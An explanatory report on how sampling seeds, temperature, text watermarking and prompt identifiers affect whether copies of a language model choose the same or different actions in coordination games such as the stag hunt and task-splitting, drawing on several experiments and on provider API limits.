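vLLM does not promise reproducible results unless the operator asks for them. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility* page, an operator who processes a fixed set of prompts offline can either make the scheduling of requests deterministic or switch on batch invariance. Only batch invariance works for a server that answers requests as they arrive. In either case the guarantee covers only runs on the same hardware with the same version of vLLM.

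In the current V1 engine, an operator can't unset the default seed of 0, because the program's worker processes need to sample the same outputs for features such as speculative decoding. The default seed fixes only the generator's starting state, and requests then use successive random numbers, so two copies on one server don't share draws. Copies on two servers could get the same draws if both servers start from 0 and receive the same requests in the same order. Giving the copies' requests the same seed does this directly.

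Customers of the large commercial providers have lost most of these controls. In the last months of 2026 the sampling temperature worked as follows:

| Provider and models | What happens if a customer sets a temperature |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, all models, newest API version | The request fails |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.7 and later, older API versions | The request fails unless the value is the default |
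| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported |
| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Supported only with reasoning switched off |
| Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash and 3.5 Flash-Lite | The service ignores the value |

The Anthropic rows come from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which says that the API version of October 21, 2026 removed temperature, top-p and top-k (which keeps only the k most likely tokens). It advises customers to steer the model through the prompt instead. Customers can still set a temperature on Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 if their software uses an older API version. Using another cloud does not avoid this restriction for newer models, since AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* page also requires temperature to be 1.0 or unset.

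OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* guide tells developers to remove temperature and top-p whenever the model reasons, and the two most capable models in the guide always reason. Google deprecated temperature, top-p and top-k for the Gemini API on July 21, 2026. For the two models released that day, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* say that the service will ignore custom values. Ignoring a value is riskier for an experimenter than returning an error, because someone who sets the temperature to zero and sees two copies disagree might blame rounding when the copies were sampling as usual.

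Not all providers offer a seed setting, and those that do make only weak promises about it. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* page does not guarantee that equal seeds give equal outputs, but each response includes a fingerprint of the system that produced it, so customers can notice when the provider changes something that might affect the result. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* page promises only a best effort to repeat a response, and the service uses a random seed by default. Microsoft, which also sells access to OpenAI's models, warns that longer responses are generally less deterministic even with a seed, which fits the way small differences accumulate over a text.

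In practice, then, anyone who wants two copies to share their randomness needs open weights and control of the server.

### Watermarks as a possible shared seed

One change in 2026 may have accidentally moved commercial models in the other direction. Since August 2, 2026, EU law has required providers to mark AI-generated text, and Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text. Google DeepMind developed this method, which changes only the sampling step. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) reports that it preserves text quality.

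Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a secret key and the few preceding words now determine which plausible next word is chosen, a job previously done by an arbitrary random number generator. Someone with the key can later test whether a text follows the resulting pattern. The watermark has no effect where only one continuation is right, as after "2 + 2 =".

Taken literally, this would give all copies of Claude a shared seed. Two copies with the same prompt have the same key and the same preceding words, so the same pseudorandom number would determine the next word in both. The numbers depend on recent words instead of position in the text, which avoids a weakness of simple seeds. If one copy inserted an extra word, the two would share numbers again once both had written the same short phrase.

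How strongly this links the copies depends on how much separate randomness each request still adds, which Anthropic's explanation does not settle. If a request added none, the same prompt would always produce the same reply apart from rounding differences, which would be easy to notice. If it adds some, the copies' choices would be partly correlated, and the gain in the stag hunt would be proportional to the correlation. An experimenter could test for the effect by comparing how often copies agree when their prompts are identical and when the last few words differ harmlessly. Foster's results show that small changes to a prompt can shift the policy itself, so the comparison would need care.

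The watermark now covers all the Claude models listed in Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, though older models may not carry it reliably at a non-default temperature. Models from different companies would not share numbers in this way, because each company has its own key.

### Identical text and identical decisions

Two hunters need only choose the same action, and a difference in wording may not affect it. The answers in the Feynman experiment differed only in phrasing, since Queens, where he was born, is part of New York City. The accuracy figures of Yuan and colleagues come closer to measuring decisions, because a model's score changes only when its final answers do. These figures understate how many answers changed, since two configurations can reach the same score by solving different problems.

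What matters is whether the texts part before or after the reasoning has settled the action. Let m be the probability that two copies' texts are still identical at that point, and suppose that copies that have already parted choose independently. Then

agreement rate = 1 − (1 − m) × 2p(1 − p)

Suppose two copies of the earlier model with ten possible openings, whose overall p is 0.42 at T = 1, share a seed. We again assume that copies with the same text so far have a 0.1 percent chance of differing at each token. Their complete texts, at 2,000 tokens, match only 14 percent of the time. But the opening determines the action, so if it is 20 tokens long, m is 0.98 and the copies choose the same action 99 percent of the time. If the model instead compared both options and chose only in the last line, m would be 0.14 and the agreement rate 58 percent, not much higher than the 51 percent for independent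 copies.

The second figure is probably too low, because copies that diverge late still share most of their argument and will often reach the same conclusion. Foster's transcripts suggest that many models settle on an action well before they state it, which also makes agreement more likely. An operator can increase agreement by asking for the action first. In the Feynman experiment, any decision made within the first 102 tokens would have been the same in all 1,000 runs, although one factual prompt is weak evidence about prompts on which the model is undecided. Asking for the action first also loses any benefit of reasoning beforehand, and it is not possible with models that always reason before they answer.

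## How much do copies of a model vary in practice?

In the stag hunt, sharing a seed raises each copy's average payoff by 4p(1 − p), which is twice the chance that two independent copies choose differently. The gain is only 0.02 if independent copies agree 99 percent of the time, but 0.8 if they agree 60 percent of the time. The payoff lost by sampling independently therefore depends on how much a model's answers to the same prompt vary in practice.

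### How often copies give the same answer

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues put 12 open questions to 16 models, such as asking them to name a city, a flower or a positive number. Each model answered each question 50 times under each of three instructions, with no memory shared between replies. One instruction asked only for a valid answer, another promised a reward for matching another language model's answer, and a third promised a reward for giving a different answer from the other model. The researchers also put the questions to 301 people in the US, who could win a real dollar. The table shows how often two randomly chosen respondents gave the same answer.

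| Instruction | Two copies of one model | Two different models | Two people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 58% | 37% | 14% |
| Match the other's answer | 72% | 53% | 31% |
| Give a different answer | 27% | 9% | 4% |

Copies agreed with each other far more often than people did under every instruction, which helped them when they had to match and hurt them when they had to differ.

An agreement rate also limits how probable the most common answer can be. The rate is the average of the answers' probabilities, weighted by those same probabilities, so it lies between the square of the most common answer's probability and that probability itself. On a question where copies agree 72 percent of the time, the most common answer therefore has a probability between 0.72 and 0.85. Between 15 and 28 percent of replies differ from it, compared with 5 percent for the example stag hunter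 at T = 1. But these questions had many equally good answers, whereas the stag hunt has only two, and one of them can have a higher payoff.

When told to match, the models more often chose answers that another player would find obvious. The number 1 made up 5.8 percent of answers when any number would do and 78.8 percent when the answers had to match. Models differed in how much they adjusted. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement rate rose from 0.61 to 0.85 when it was told to match and fell to 0.12 when it was told to differ. Gemma 3 27B's rate was 0.92 or 0.93 under all three instructions, so the promised reward made almost no difference.

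The rise from 58 to 72 percent can't be credited to the reward alone, because the prompts that offered a reward also told the model to think thoroughly before it answered. Thinking about how to match can itself introduce differences. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote no reasoning for the plain questions and about seven sentences per answer when it tried to match, and its agreement rate fell from 0.89 to 0.79. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Phi-4 also began to reason and agreed slightly less often. Llama 3.3 did too, but its agreement rate rose from 0.68 to 0.81.

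Ballestero and colleagues also prove that if two users give the same message to the same deterministic algorithm, they receive the highest possible payoff in a game that rewards matching and the lowest possible payoff in a game that rewards differing. This is because deterministic copies given the same message always agree, and the expected payoff is the agreement rate in the first game and one minus the agreement rate in the second. In the stag hunt, though, deterministic copies may both choose hare, which gives them a lower payoff than both choosing stag.

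The agreement rate in the matching task rose by only 1.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.4, when the researchers changed the prompt to describe the other player as an identical copy rather than as another language model. The models' written reasoning changed more than their answers did, and included many more arguments about which answer was uniquely obvious. This is only a weak test of mirrored choice, because a model that looks for the most obvious answer would give the same one whether its partner is a copy or a different model.

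### When an average of one half hides a fixed habit

Foster's matching-pennies experiments come closer to the two-action case. The matching player earns the base prize for a mismatch, twice that for matching on one action, and k times the base prize for matching on the other, where k is 2, 4 or 8. The mismatching player earns twice the base prize for a mismatch and the base prize for a match. In equilibrium, the matching player chooses each action half the time, whatever k is, and the mismatching player has a 1/k probability of choosing the action whose matching prize is k times the base.

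After reasoning, the models were far from this. With k = 8, each of the six models chose the enlarged prize in 95 to 99.7 percent of its replies when playing the matching role. In an earlier experiment by the economists Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt, 96 percent of people did the same.

With k = 2, the models almost always chose whichever action the prompt listed first. Gemma 4 31B did so in all 1,440 of its replies, Qwen3.8 27B in 1,432 of 1,440, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning in 1,438, and the three commercial models in at least 348 of 360. Foster had written 12 versions of each prompt, half with one action first and half with the other, so each model chose each action about half the time overall. This made the models appear to do much better, because the prizes at k = 2 give the matching player no reason to prefer either action and the equilibrium requires choosing each half the time.

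If two copies receive the same version of a prompt, their average agreement rate over all versions is

agreement rate = p̄² + (1 − p̄)² + 2Var(p)

where p̄ is the average of p over the versions and Var(p) is its variance. A model that tosses a fair coin on every prompt has p̄ = 0.5 and a variance of zero, so its copies agree half the time. A model that always takes the first option also has p̄ = 0.5, but its p is 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the rest. The variance is then 0.25, and its copies always agree. In Foster's data, copies of the six models agreed in 94 to 100 percent of these decisions.

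The difference would matter a lot in a stag hunt. On average, two copies that toss coins earn 2.5 each, while two that always take the first option earn 3.5 each if they get the same prompt, because they hunt stag together half the time and hare together the other half. The listing order then works like a shared seed. If one copy's prompt lists stag first and the other's lists hare first, they never match, and they earn 1.5 each on average.

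Older models behaved similarly in the stag hunt itself. Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, gave four models a version with the actions labelled A and B. When GPT-4o answered without reasoning, it chose A in 25 percent of replies if the prompt listed A first and in 74 percent if it listed B first. The average over the two orders is 49.5 percent, which an analyst could easily mistake for indifference. GPT-3.5 chose A 67 percent of the time when A came first and never when B came first.

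### Whether reasoning makes copies more alike

The next table gives the percentage of pairs of copies that chose the same action in Foster's game with k = 4. The three commercial models played only with reasoning.

| Model | Matching role, immediate answer | Matching role, after reasoning | Differing role, immediate answer | Differing role, after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 60 | 99 | 54 | 95 |
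| Gemma 4 31B | 97 | 100 | 83 | 73 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 55 | 95 | 56 | 89 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | n/a | 97 | n/a | 69 |
| GPT-6 Luna | n/a | 96 | n/a | 57 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | n/a | 57 | n/a | 100 |

Reasoning usually made copies agree more, often by a wide margin. If copies of Qwen3.8 27B varied this much in a stag hunt, a shared seed would raise the average payoff by 0.8 when they answered immediately and by 0.02 when they reasoned first.

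The exceptions occur where a model can argue for either action. Gemma 4 31B agreed with its copies less often after reasoning in the role that rewards differing from the opponent. In the replies that Foster read, its copies settled on different arguments, as did Claude Haiku 5.5's copies in the same role. Some broke the tie by joint earnings, while others expected the opponent to go for the large prize. In the matching role, copies of Gemini 3.8 Flash split in a similar way over what the opponent would expect. The stag hunt also has a good argument on each side, since stag pays more and hare is safer. Copies of a model that finds the two arguments about equally convincing could split there too, even if each copy is sure of its answer.

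More reasoning doesn't reliably help copies find the same answer. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave more than 20 models multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had used to study how people coordinate without talking. They varied how much two of the models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, reasoned, and found no clear gain from more reasoning. The larger model often wrote a long rationale and then chose an option by its position, for example by taking the first one.

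The setup made the habit of picking the first option look worse than it would be for copies with identical prompts. Aharon and colleagues ran each question 30 times in each of three random orders. If every run picks the first option, and each order starts with a different option, only about a third of all pairs of runs match. Two copies given the options in the same order would always match.

### What temperature does

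Ballestero and colleagues repeated their experiment on ten of the models at the lowest and highest temperatures each allowed. The lowest temperatures raised the agreement rate by a statistically significant amount under all three instructions. The highest temperatures lowered it under all three, but not by enough to rule out chance. Even at these extremes, copies matched one another more often than people did, and people were better at giving different answers. Raising the temperature can therefore make copies somewhat better at differing and somewhat worse at matching, but the models' preferences for particular answers have a larger effect.

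Foster's sweep covers more temperatures, but only for immediate answers by the three open-weight models, which ran on local hardware with no truncation. For each of 216 prompt versions, Foster counted how often the model chose its less frequent action. The table also shows how many versions had at least 95 percent of replies giving the same action.

| Model | Less common action, T = 0.25 | Less common action, T = 1 | Nearly fixed versions, T = 0.25 | Nearly fixed versions, T = 1 |
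|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 9.3% | 28.9% | 122 | 7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.5% | 4.5% | 201 | 176 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 18.4% | 36.1% | 75 | 0 |

The same change in temperature had very different effects on the three models. At T = 1, Qwen3.8 27B's answers varied on almost every prompt, while Gemma 4 31B's were still nearly fixed on four out of five. Even at T = 1.5, Gemma's less common action reached only 6.9 percent. An operator therefore can't reliably predict from temperature alone how often copies will disagree.

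These figures also allow a rough check on the softmax formula. If Qwen3.8 27B had the same logit gap on every prompt, its 28.9 percent share for the less common action at T = 1 would imply a gap of 0.90. At T = 0.25, that gap would produce the less common action in only 2.7 percent of replies, but the model chose it in 9.3 percent. This is probably because the gap varies between prompts. On some prompts the two actions are almost tied, so the model chooses each about half the time even at a low temperature.

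Raising the temperature pushed Gemma 4 31B towards one half and further from equilibrium in the differing role, but the same push can bring a model closer to equilibrium. In the matching role with k = 8, where the equilibrium is one half, Qwen3.8 27B chose the enlarged prize 76.7 percent of the time at T = 0.25 and 65.1 percent at T = 1.25.

Very high temperatures also produce replies that are not valid choices. Foster dropped any temperature at which fewer than 95 percent of replies were valid. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning failed this test at T = 1.25, Qwen3.8 27B at T = 1.5 and Gemma 4 31B at T = 2, where 13 percent of its replies were unusable. The stag hunter in the example can only say "stag" or "hare", but a real model at a high temperature might sometimes name neither, and its partner would then hunt alone.

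In *AI Agents Can Coordinate Beyond Human Scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2025) studied groups of agents that repeatedly chose between two arbitrary opinions. The agents, which ran on models from 2023 and 2024, followed the majority about as strongly at temperatures of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0. Each agent saw a list of everyone else's current opinions, so the result does not show how temperature affects copies that cannot observe one another.

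### Models cannot carry out stated probabilities

As an earlier section showed, when a prompt asked Foster's models to choose a letter three quarters of the time, they always chose it. They did much the same at the other stated probabilities, which ran from 1 to 99 percent. When the models reasoned first and the probabilities were unequal, Qwen3.8 27B and Gemma 4 31B chose the more likely letter in all 3,840 of their replies, and Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in all 960 of theirs. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter 6 times in 960, and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 46 times in 3,840. Exact randomising would have produced the less likely letter about 166 times in 960.

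The errors are about as large as they would be if the models always picked the more likely letter. A model that did this, and split its answers evenly when the two letters were equally likely, would miss the stated probability by 15.4 percentage points on average over the nine values. The six models missed by 15.5 to 18.7 points, and almost all of the excess over 15.4 comes from prompts that asked for an even split. In 84 percent of its answers to those prompts, GPT-6 Luna chose the letter whose probability the prompt stated. Gemini 3.8 Flash chose that letter 51 percent of the time, which looks accurate, but this is the average of 35 percent when the prompt listed the letter first and 67 percent when it listed the letter second.

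A crude keyword search found an imaginary random draw, such as the result of a die roll, in 82 percent of Nemotron's replies and 65 percent of Gemma's. Gemma never chose the less likely letter, so its imaginary draws must have favoured the likely one every time. The model samples the digits of an imagined number from its own probabilities, as it does any other text, and those probabilities can be heavily skewed.

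Changing the temperature did not make any of the three open-weight models choose letters at the requested probabilities. For immediate answers, Qwen3.8 27B's average error fell from 17.6 points at T = 0.25 to 9.1 at T = 1, then rose slightly at T = 1.25. Gemma 4 31B chose the more likely letter in all 23,040 immediate answers where the letters had unequal probabilities, at temperatures up to 1.5. Nemotron 3.5 Lightning tended to choose the letter whose probability the instruction stated first, and chose it 56 percent of the time even when that probability was 1 percent.

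Showing a model its own earlier choices improved the averages without making the choices random. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of the previous ones. When asked for an even split, five of the six models came within about five percentage points of it, but only by switching letters in 80 to 99 percent of consecutive decisions. All 48 of Gemma 4 31B's sequences contained exactly five of each letter. Two copies that always alternate and start with the same letter would match in every round, even though each would choose the two letters equally often.

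Ballestero and colleagues found a milder version of the same failure. They asked models to list 100 valid answers to a question, or all of them for months and letters, and then pick one uniformly at random. Copies still agreed on 12 percent of picks, compared with about 2 percent expected from uniform choices over identical lists.

In the stag hunt, this inability does not hurt the copies unless the goal is to play the mixed equilibrium. It matters more when the copies need to choose different actions.

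### Random numbers from outside the model

The random-number tool that brought Foster's models close to the 75 percent target also worked for the other stated probabilities. It returned a number between 0 and 1, and the prompt let the models decide whether to call it and how to use the number. In the stated-probability task, the models called it in nearly every decision, and their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 percentage points. Sampling error alone would produce about 2.5 points for the commercial models and 1.3 for the open-weight ones, which gave more replies.

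In the matching-pennies game, where no one told the models to randomise, their use of the tool varied widely. The table covers the matching role with k = 8, where the equilibrium agreement rate is 50 percent.

| Model | Decisions in which it drew a number | Agreement between copies without the tool | Agreement with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 98% | 90% | 52% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 92% | 94% | 50% |
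| GPT-6 Luna | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 55% | 99% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 98% | 66% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 99% | 98% |

Gemma 4 31B almost never drew a random number here, although it drew one in 99 percent of decisions when k was 2 and the prizes favoured neither action. A model with access to the tool may therefore not use it to randomise.

In the table, each decision received its own random number, so the tool caused disagreement among copies that would otherwise have agreed at least nine times out of ten. An operator who gives such a tool to copies in a stag hunt, where they need to match, could create mismatches that their reasoning would have avoided.

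If the operator gives both copies the same number, they also need the same rule for using it. Most replies in the stated-probability task chose the letter with stated probability π if the number was below π. Some reversed this rule and chose that letter if the number was at least 1 − π, which has the same probability but often gives a different choice. Gemma 4 31B used the reversed rule in only 31 of 3,840 decisions with unequal probabilities, but in 201 of 480 decisions with an even split, where the two rules always give opposite choices. If two copies with the same number picked between the rules independently at the even-split rate, they would agree on only 51 percent of even-split decisions.

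That figure is a worst case. Many copies may assign low numbers to whichever letter the prompt lists first, and two copies with the same prompt would then use the same rule. The operator can remove the uncertainty by stating the rule in the prompt.

### Copies in a stag hunt

Sinishaw and colleagues tested copies on seven kinds of two-player game, including the stag hunt, with two to ten actions each. They used 13 models: Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and 11 open-weight models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Two copies of a model, with independent seeds, each saw the payoff table and played once. In the prompt, the researchers told each copy to maximise its own reward and said that the other player ran the same model.

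The score is 0 if the copies' combined payoff equals that of the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 if they reach the best joint outcome and −1 if they reach the worst joint outcome. In the stag hunt, Gemma 3 12B and Mistral 7B scored between 0.7 and 0.9, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00. Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of game.

With the stag hunt payoffs used so far, the pair gets 6 in total in the worst symmetric equilibrium and 8 in the best outcome. Two copies that each hunt stag with probability p, where p is at least 0.75, therefore score p(4p − 3). The example model at T = 1 would score 0.76. A score of 0.7 corresponds to p = 0.94, and 0.9 to p = 0.98. The researchers used different payoffs, so these values only indicate the scale.

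Like an average choice share, a score can hide a fixed habit. Sinishaw and colleagues rotated the action labels between trials so that a preference for one position wouldn't look like coordination. If a model always hunted stag under 70 percent of the rotations and always hunted hare under the rest, its copies would match every time but still score 0.7 on average.

A larger problem for measuring sampling noise is that the scores do not come from sampled actions. Each copy wrote down a probability for every action, and the researchers calculated the expected payoff from the two sets of probabilities. Seeds and temperature could therefore affect the scores only by changing the probabilities a copy wrote. Foster found that models rarely act with the probabilities they have been asked to follow, so the stated probabilities may be a poor guide to what the copies would do.

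Suppose two copies each state a 70 percent probability of choosing stag. With these payoffs, their expected total is 5.72 and their score is about −0.09, slightly worse than the equilibrium. If each took its more likely action, as Foster's models did, both would hunt stag and score 1. The score calculated from stated probabilities could also be too high, because a copy that states 100 percent for stag in one reply might choose hare when another prompt asks it for an action.

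The experiment also can't show how much the copies gained from knowing they were copies, because every prompt included this information. The small effect that Ballestero and colleagues found suggests the models might have done about as well without it, at least in games that reward matching.

Groups did worse than pairs in most of the games that Sinishaw and colleagues tested. The team games had four to six copies split into two teams, and only the 11 open-weight models played them because the two commercial models would have cost too much to run. The team game closest to a group stag hunt is a threshold game in which both teams earn a reward only if enough members of each choose the right action. With two actions, all 11 models scored above the equilibrium, between 0.06 and 0.59. With three actions, the scores fell to between −0.02 and 0.24. Scores in the two-player games did not fall in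 this way as the number of actions grew.

None of these experiments tested how temperature or a shared seed affects copies playing a stag hunt. Sinishaw and colleagues always gave the copies independent seeds and fixed the temperature at 0.7 for the two-player games, except for GPT-5.6 Luna, which ran at its default. An experimenter with an open-weight model could test both with little compute by running one stag hunt prompt several hundred times at each temperature to estimate p, then pairing copies with equal and with different seeds. If the theory is right, sharing a seed should raise the average payoff by 4p(1 − p).

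## When copies need to choose differently

In the stag hunt, randomness hurts copies because they lose something whenever their choices differ. In many other tasks, copies do better when they choose differently. Two copies searching a building should take different floors, and two copies repairing a program should work on different bugs. If their prompts are identical, their policies are identical too, and random draws may be the only thing that can lead them to different choices.

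### Two copies and two tasks

Suppose two copies each choose task A or task B, and the pair succeeds only if they choose different tasks. If each copy independently chooses A with probability p, the pair succeeds with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 0.5, where the pair succeeds half the time. With a common seed and identical prompts, the copies always choose the same task and never succeed. The same happens with greedy decoding, unless rounding differences lead the copies to different choices.

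In the table, the example model's logit gap of 2.94 favours stag in one game and task A in the other. The draws are independent in both games.

| Temperature | p | Stag hunt: average payoff per copy | Two tasks: chance of splitting up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.997 | 3.99 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 3.76 | 9.5% |
| 2 | 0.81 | 3.21 | 30% |
| 4 | 0.68 | 2.80 | 44% |

On the classical view, the two-task game has a symmetric mixed equilibrium in which each copy flips a fair coin. It also has two better equilibria, in which one copy takes A and the other takes B, but copies with identical prompts can't tell which of them should take which task. On the shared-policy view, fair coins are best because the chance that the copies choose differently, 2p(1 − p), peaks at p = 0.5, as it did for the two taxis that should split up. The best shared policy in the stag hunt, by contrast, had no randomness. Making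 the copies choose the same task is the worst thing an operator can do here, because the value of a shared seed is negative when different choices score higher than matching ones.

With more copies, independent draws do worse. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove a limit for N copies that draw independently from one set of probabilities over K tasks. The chance that they all choose different tasks is at most

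(1 − 1/K)(1 − 2/K) … (1 − (N − 1)/K)

and they reach it only by choosing uniformly. For two copies the reason is simple. They collide with a probability equal to the sum of the squared task probabilities, and that sum is never less than 1/K. If there are exactly as many tasks as copies, the limit is 22 percent for three copies, 9 percent for four and about 1 in 2,750 for ten. No better model, cleverer shared prompt or higher temperature can get past it, because it depends only on N and K.

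### Identical processors on a ring

Computer scientists met the same obstacle in networks of identical machines. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that no deterministic program can guarantee that indistinguishable processors in a ring of arbitrary size will choose exactly one leader in finite time. Itai and Rodeh recount her argument for a ring of four in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*. Processors opposite each other are always in the same state, so if one becomes leader, so does the other.

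*Leader Election*, a chapter of lecture notes, gives a short proof that identical deterministic processors in a ring can't elect a leader if they all act in step. They start in the same state. In each round they send and receive the same messages and do the same computation, so they end the round in the same state too. This is true even if they know how many processors there are.

Unlike the stag hunters, these processors can exchange messages, but this doesn't help them. Two identical deterministic copies with a message channel would both announce that they were taking task A, both notice the clash and both switch to B. They need some difference between them, and computer scientists call creating such a difference "symmetry breaking".

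Itai and Rodeh supply the difference with random draws. Their simplest algorithm, for a ring whose size the processors know, works in rounds:

1. Each processor still in the running becomes a candidate with probability 1/a, where a is the number still in the running.
2. Each candidate sends a marker around the ring, so that every processor can count the candidates.
3. A sole candidate becomes the leader. If there are several, only they stay in the running. If there are none, everyone tries again.

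For large rings this takes about 2.44 rounds on average. With two processors, each round has a one-in-two chance of producing exactly one candidate, so the average is two rounds, and the chance of still being undecided after ten is 1 in 1,024. The algorithm could in principle run forever, which is why Angluin's result doesn't rule it out.

It requires each processor to have its own independent random number generator, since two processors with a common seed would become candidates together in every round. The processors also need to see how each round came out. Copies may lack one or both. Two copies that choose once and cannot communicate get a single round, so their chance of success stays at one half.

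### A label in place of a coin

The problem is easier if the processors have unique names, because the one with the highest name can lead. Copies of a language model can use names too, if the operator puts a different one in each prompt.

Yuan, Fang and colleagues tested this with two copies of the open-weight model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which had to take eight targets within ten steps. At each step, both copies chose a target simultaneously, without exchanging messages. In the splitting version, they took targets only if they chose different ones, and in the matching version, only if they chose the same one. Each copy was prompted to work out from the scene whether the targets needed dividing or sharing, and then to act according to its role. The table shows how often the copies finished.

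| What told the copies apart | Splitting, T = 0 | Splitting, T = 1 | Matching, T = 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.7% | 11.3% | 100% |
| The names "A0" and "A1" | 92.7% | 99.3% | 100% |
| The names "Leader" and "Follower" | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |

The 11.3 percent is far below the roughly 98 percent of runs in which two copies would clear all eight targets within ten steps if they chose uniformly among those remaining. Sampling at T = 1 was far from uniform, probably because both copies tended to work through the targets in the same order. Raising the temperature is therefore a poor way to make copies with strong preferences choose differently, even in a task where a few fair coin tosses would be enough.

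Copies with different names also need a rule that connects each name to a choice. When two copies knew they were named Leader and Follower but had no instructions on which targets each should choose, they never finished a splitting game at temperature zero.

Asking each copy to predict the other was less reliable. The copies predicted their partner's target with over 90 percent accuracy when they had to match, but with about 30 percent accuracy when they had to split up. If a copy expects its partner to take the red ball and goes for the blue one, its partner does the same, so both go for the blue ball.

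Accidental differences between prompts can also separate copies. With a plain reasoning prompt at T = 0.7, pairs given the targets in the same order finished 40.7 percent of splitting games and 96.7 percent of matching games. Reversing the list for one copy raised the splitting figure to 94.7 percent and cut the matching figure to zero, because each copy tended to pick the target at the top of its own list.

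Some models can work out for themselves how to use a name to choose differently from their copies. *LoopBench* (Parsaee, Talebirad and colleagues, 2025) placed copies on rings of 3, 5 or 11 nodes and asked each to pick one of two colours that its neighbours weren't using. On a ring with an odd number of nodes, at least one pair of neighbours must clash, and copies that all switch colour together clash forever. GPT-4.1 Nano, sampled at T = 1, barely improved on its starting position. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 did much better, partly by noting that a node in conflict should wait a turn before switching. A simple program that updated its colour with probability 0.3 came closer to the best colouring than o3 on all three rings, though o3 was steadier. In a small extra trial, a copy of GPT-5.1 proposed that the node with the smallest number should switch while the others stayed put.

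Sinishaw and colleagues included games that reward choosing differently, and several open-weight models did worse in them than random choice would. Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 4B all scored below −0.5, which in a two-action game means choosing different actions less than a quarter of the time. The same models scored above zero in games that reward matching.

The two commercial models did much better, but possibly not by randomising. In the simplest two-action game, two copies with identical prompts cannot average above zero. Gemini 3.5 Flash averaged 0.89 over the two-action games, which is too high for it to have scored zero in that one, so something probably distinguished the copies. The researchers ran them as Player 1 and Player 2, and a copy that knows its number can use it to choose differently from the other. Their paper, however, describes the agents as having no index to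 break the tie.

### An identifier that works like a seed

Copies can use sources of variation other than the sampler. In a group task run by Ezaki and colleagues, four separate calls to one model each decided whether to take part. In the prompt, the researchers set a target share of one third and told the agents to minimise the expected value of (f − 1/3)², where f is the share that takes part. They did not ask for random choices or give the size of the group. They left the sampling settings unchanged, so each call drew its tokens independently.

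If all four agents join independently with probability one third, the expected loss is (1/3)(2/3)/4, or 0.056. If they have the same chance of joining but always make the same choice, the expected loss is four times as large, 0.222. If nobody ever joins, it is 0.111. The loss is lowest, at 0.007, when exactly one agent joins, but this requires agreed roles.

Each prompt also contained an irrelevant subject line and, in most conditions, a random 128-bit identifier for the agent, written as 32 hexadecimal digits. The identifier influenced the choice of every model that reasoned before answering. GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini Flash models mostly divided it by the largest possible value and joined if the result was below the target. Under this rule, an agent whose identifier starts with 38 joins because the result is about 0.22, while an agent whose identifier starts with b4 gets about 0.70 and stays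 out. GPT-5.4 mini tended to check whether the number was divisible by three. The three models that allowed reasoning to be switched off followed neither rule without it.

The threshold rule is like the dart example at the start, with the identifier in place of the dart. It works well if each agent has its own random identifier. The table gives the results for 64 groups per condition.

| Identifying line in the prompt | GPT-6 Sol: share joining | GPT-6 Sol: unanimous groups | GPT-6 Sol: loss | Gemini 3.8 Flash: share joining | Gemini 3.8 Flash: unanimous groups | Gemini 3.8 Flash: loss |
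|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 39% | 0.067 | 0% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Private random identifiers | 36% | 13% | 0.041 | 30% | 20% | 0.047 |
| One shared random identifier | 36% | 91% | 0.211 | 32% | 88% | 0.192 |
| Identifiers from the same millisecond | 95% | 78% | 0.385 | 93% | 73% | 0.368 |

With a shared identifier, the average share joining stayed close to one third, so checking only the average would not have revealed the problem. But 91 and 88 percent of groups were unanimous, compared with the 19 and 22 percent expected from independent choices, and the losses were 3.8 and 3.5 times those from independent draws.

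Identical prompts alone were not enough to make four copies of GPT-6 Sol agree. Without an identifier in the prompt, only 39 percent of groups were unanimous, close to the 33 percent expected from independent choices. The copies chose differently because sampling varied their reasoning. When the prompt contained a number that all four could use, sampling made little difference to their choices.

The identifiers created in the same millisecond were all different, but they failed because they were UUIDv7s, a common type that begins with the time of creation. Read as a number, a UUIDv7 created in September 2026 is about 1/157 of the maximum, so nearly every agent was below the threshold of one third of the maximum and joined. New UUIDv7s will stay below that threshold until about the year 4943.

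Numbering the agents 1 to 4 didn't produce a threshold. GPT-6 Sol's agents joined in 92, 2, 100 and 34 percent of groups respectively, so they chose differently when numbered, but too many joined. GPT-6 Luna depended less on identifiers in general, and giving its agents the same identifier made only 33 percent of its groups unanimous.

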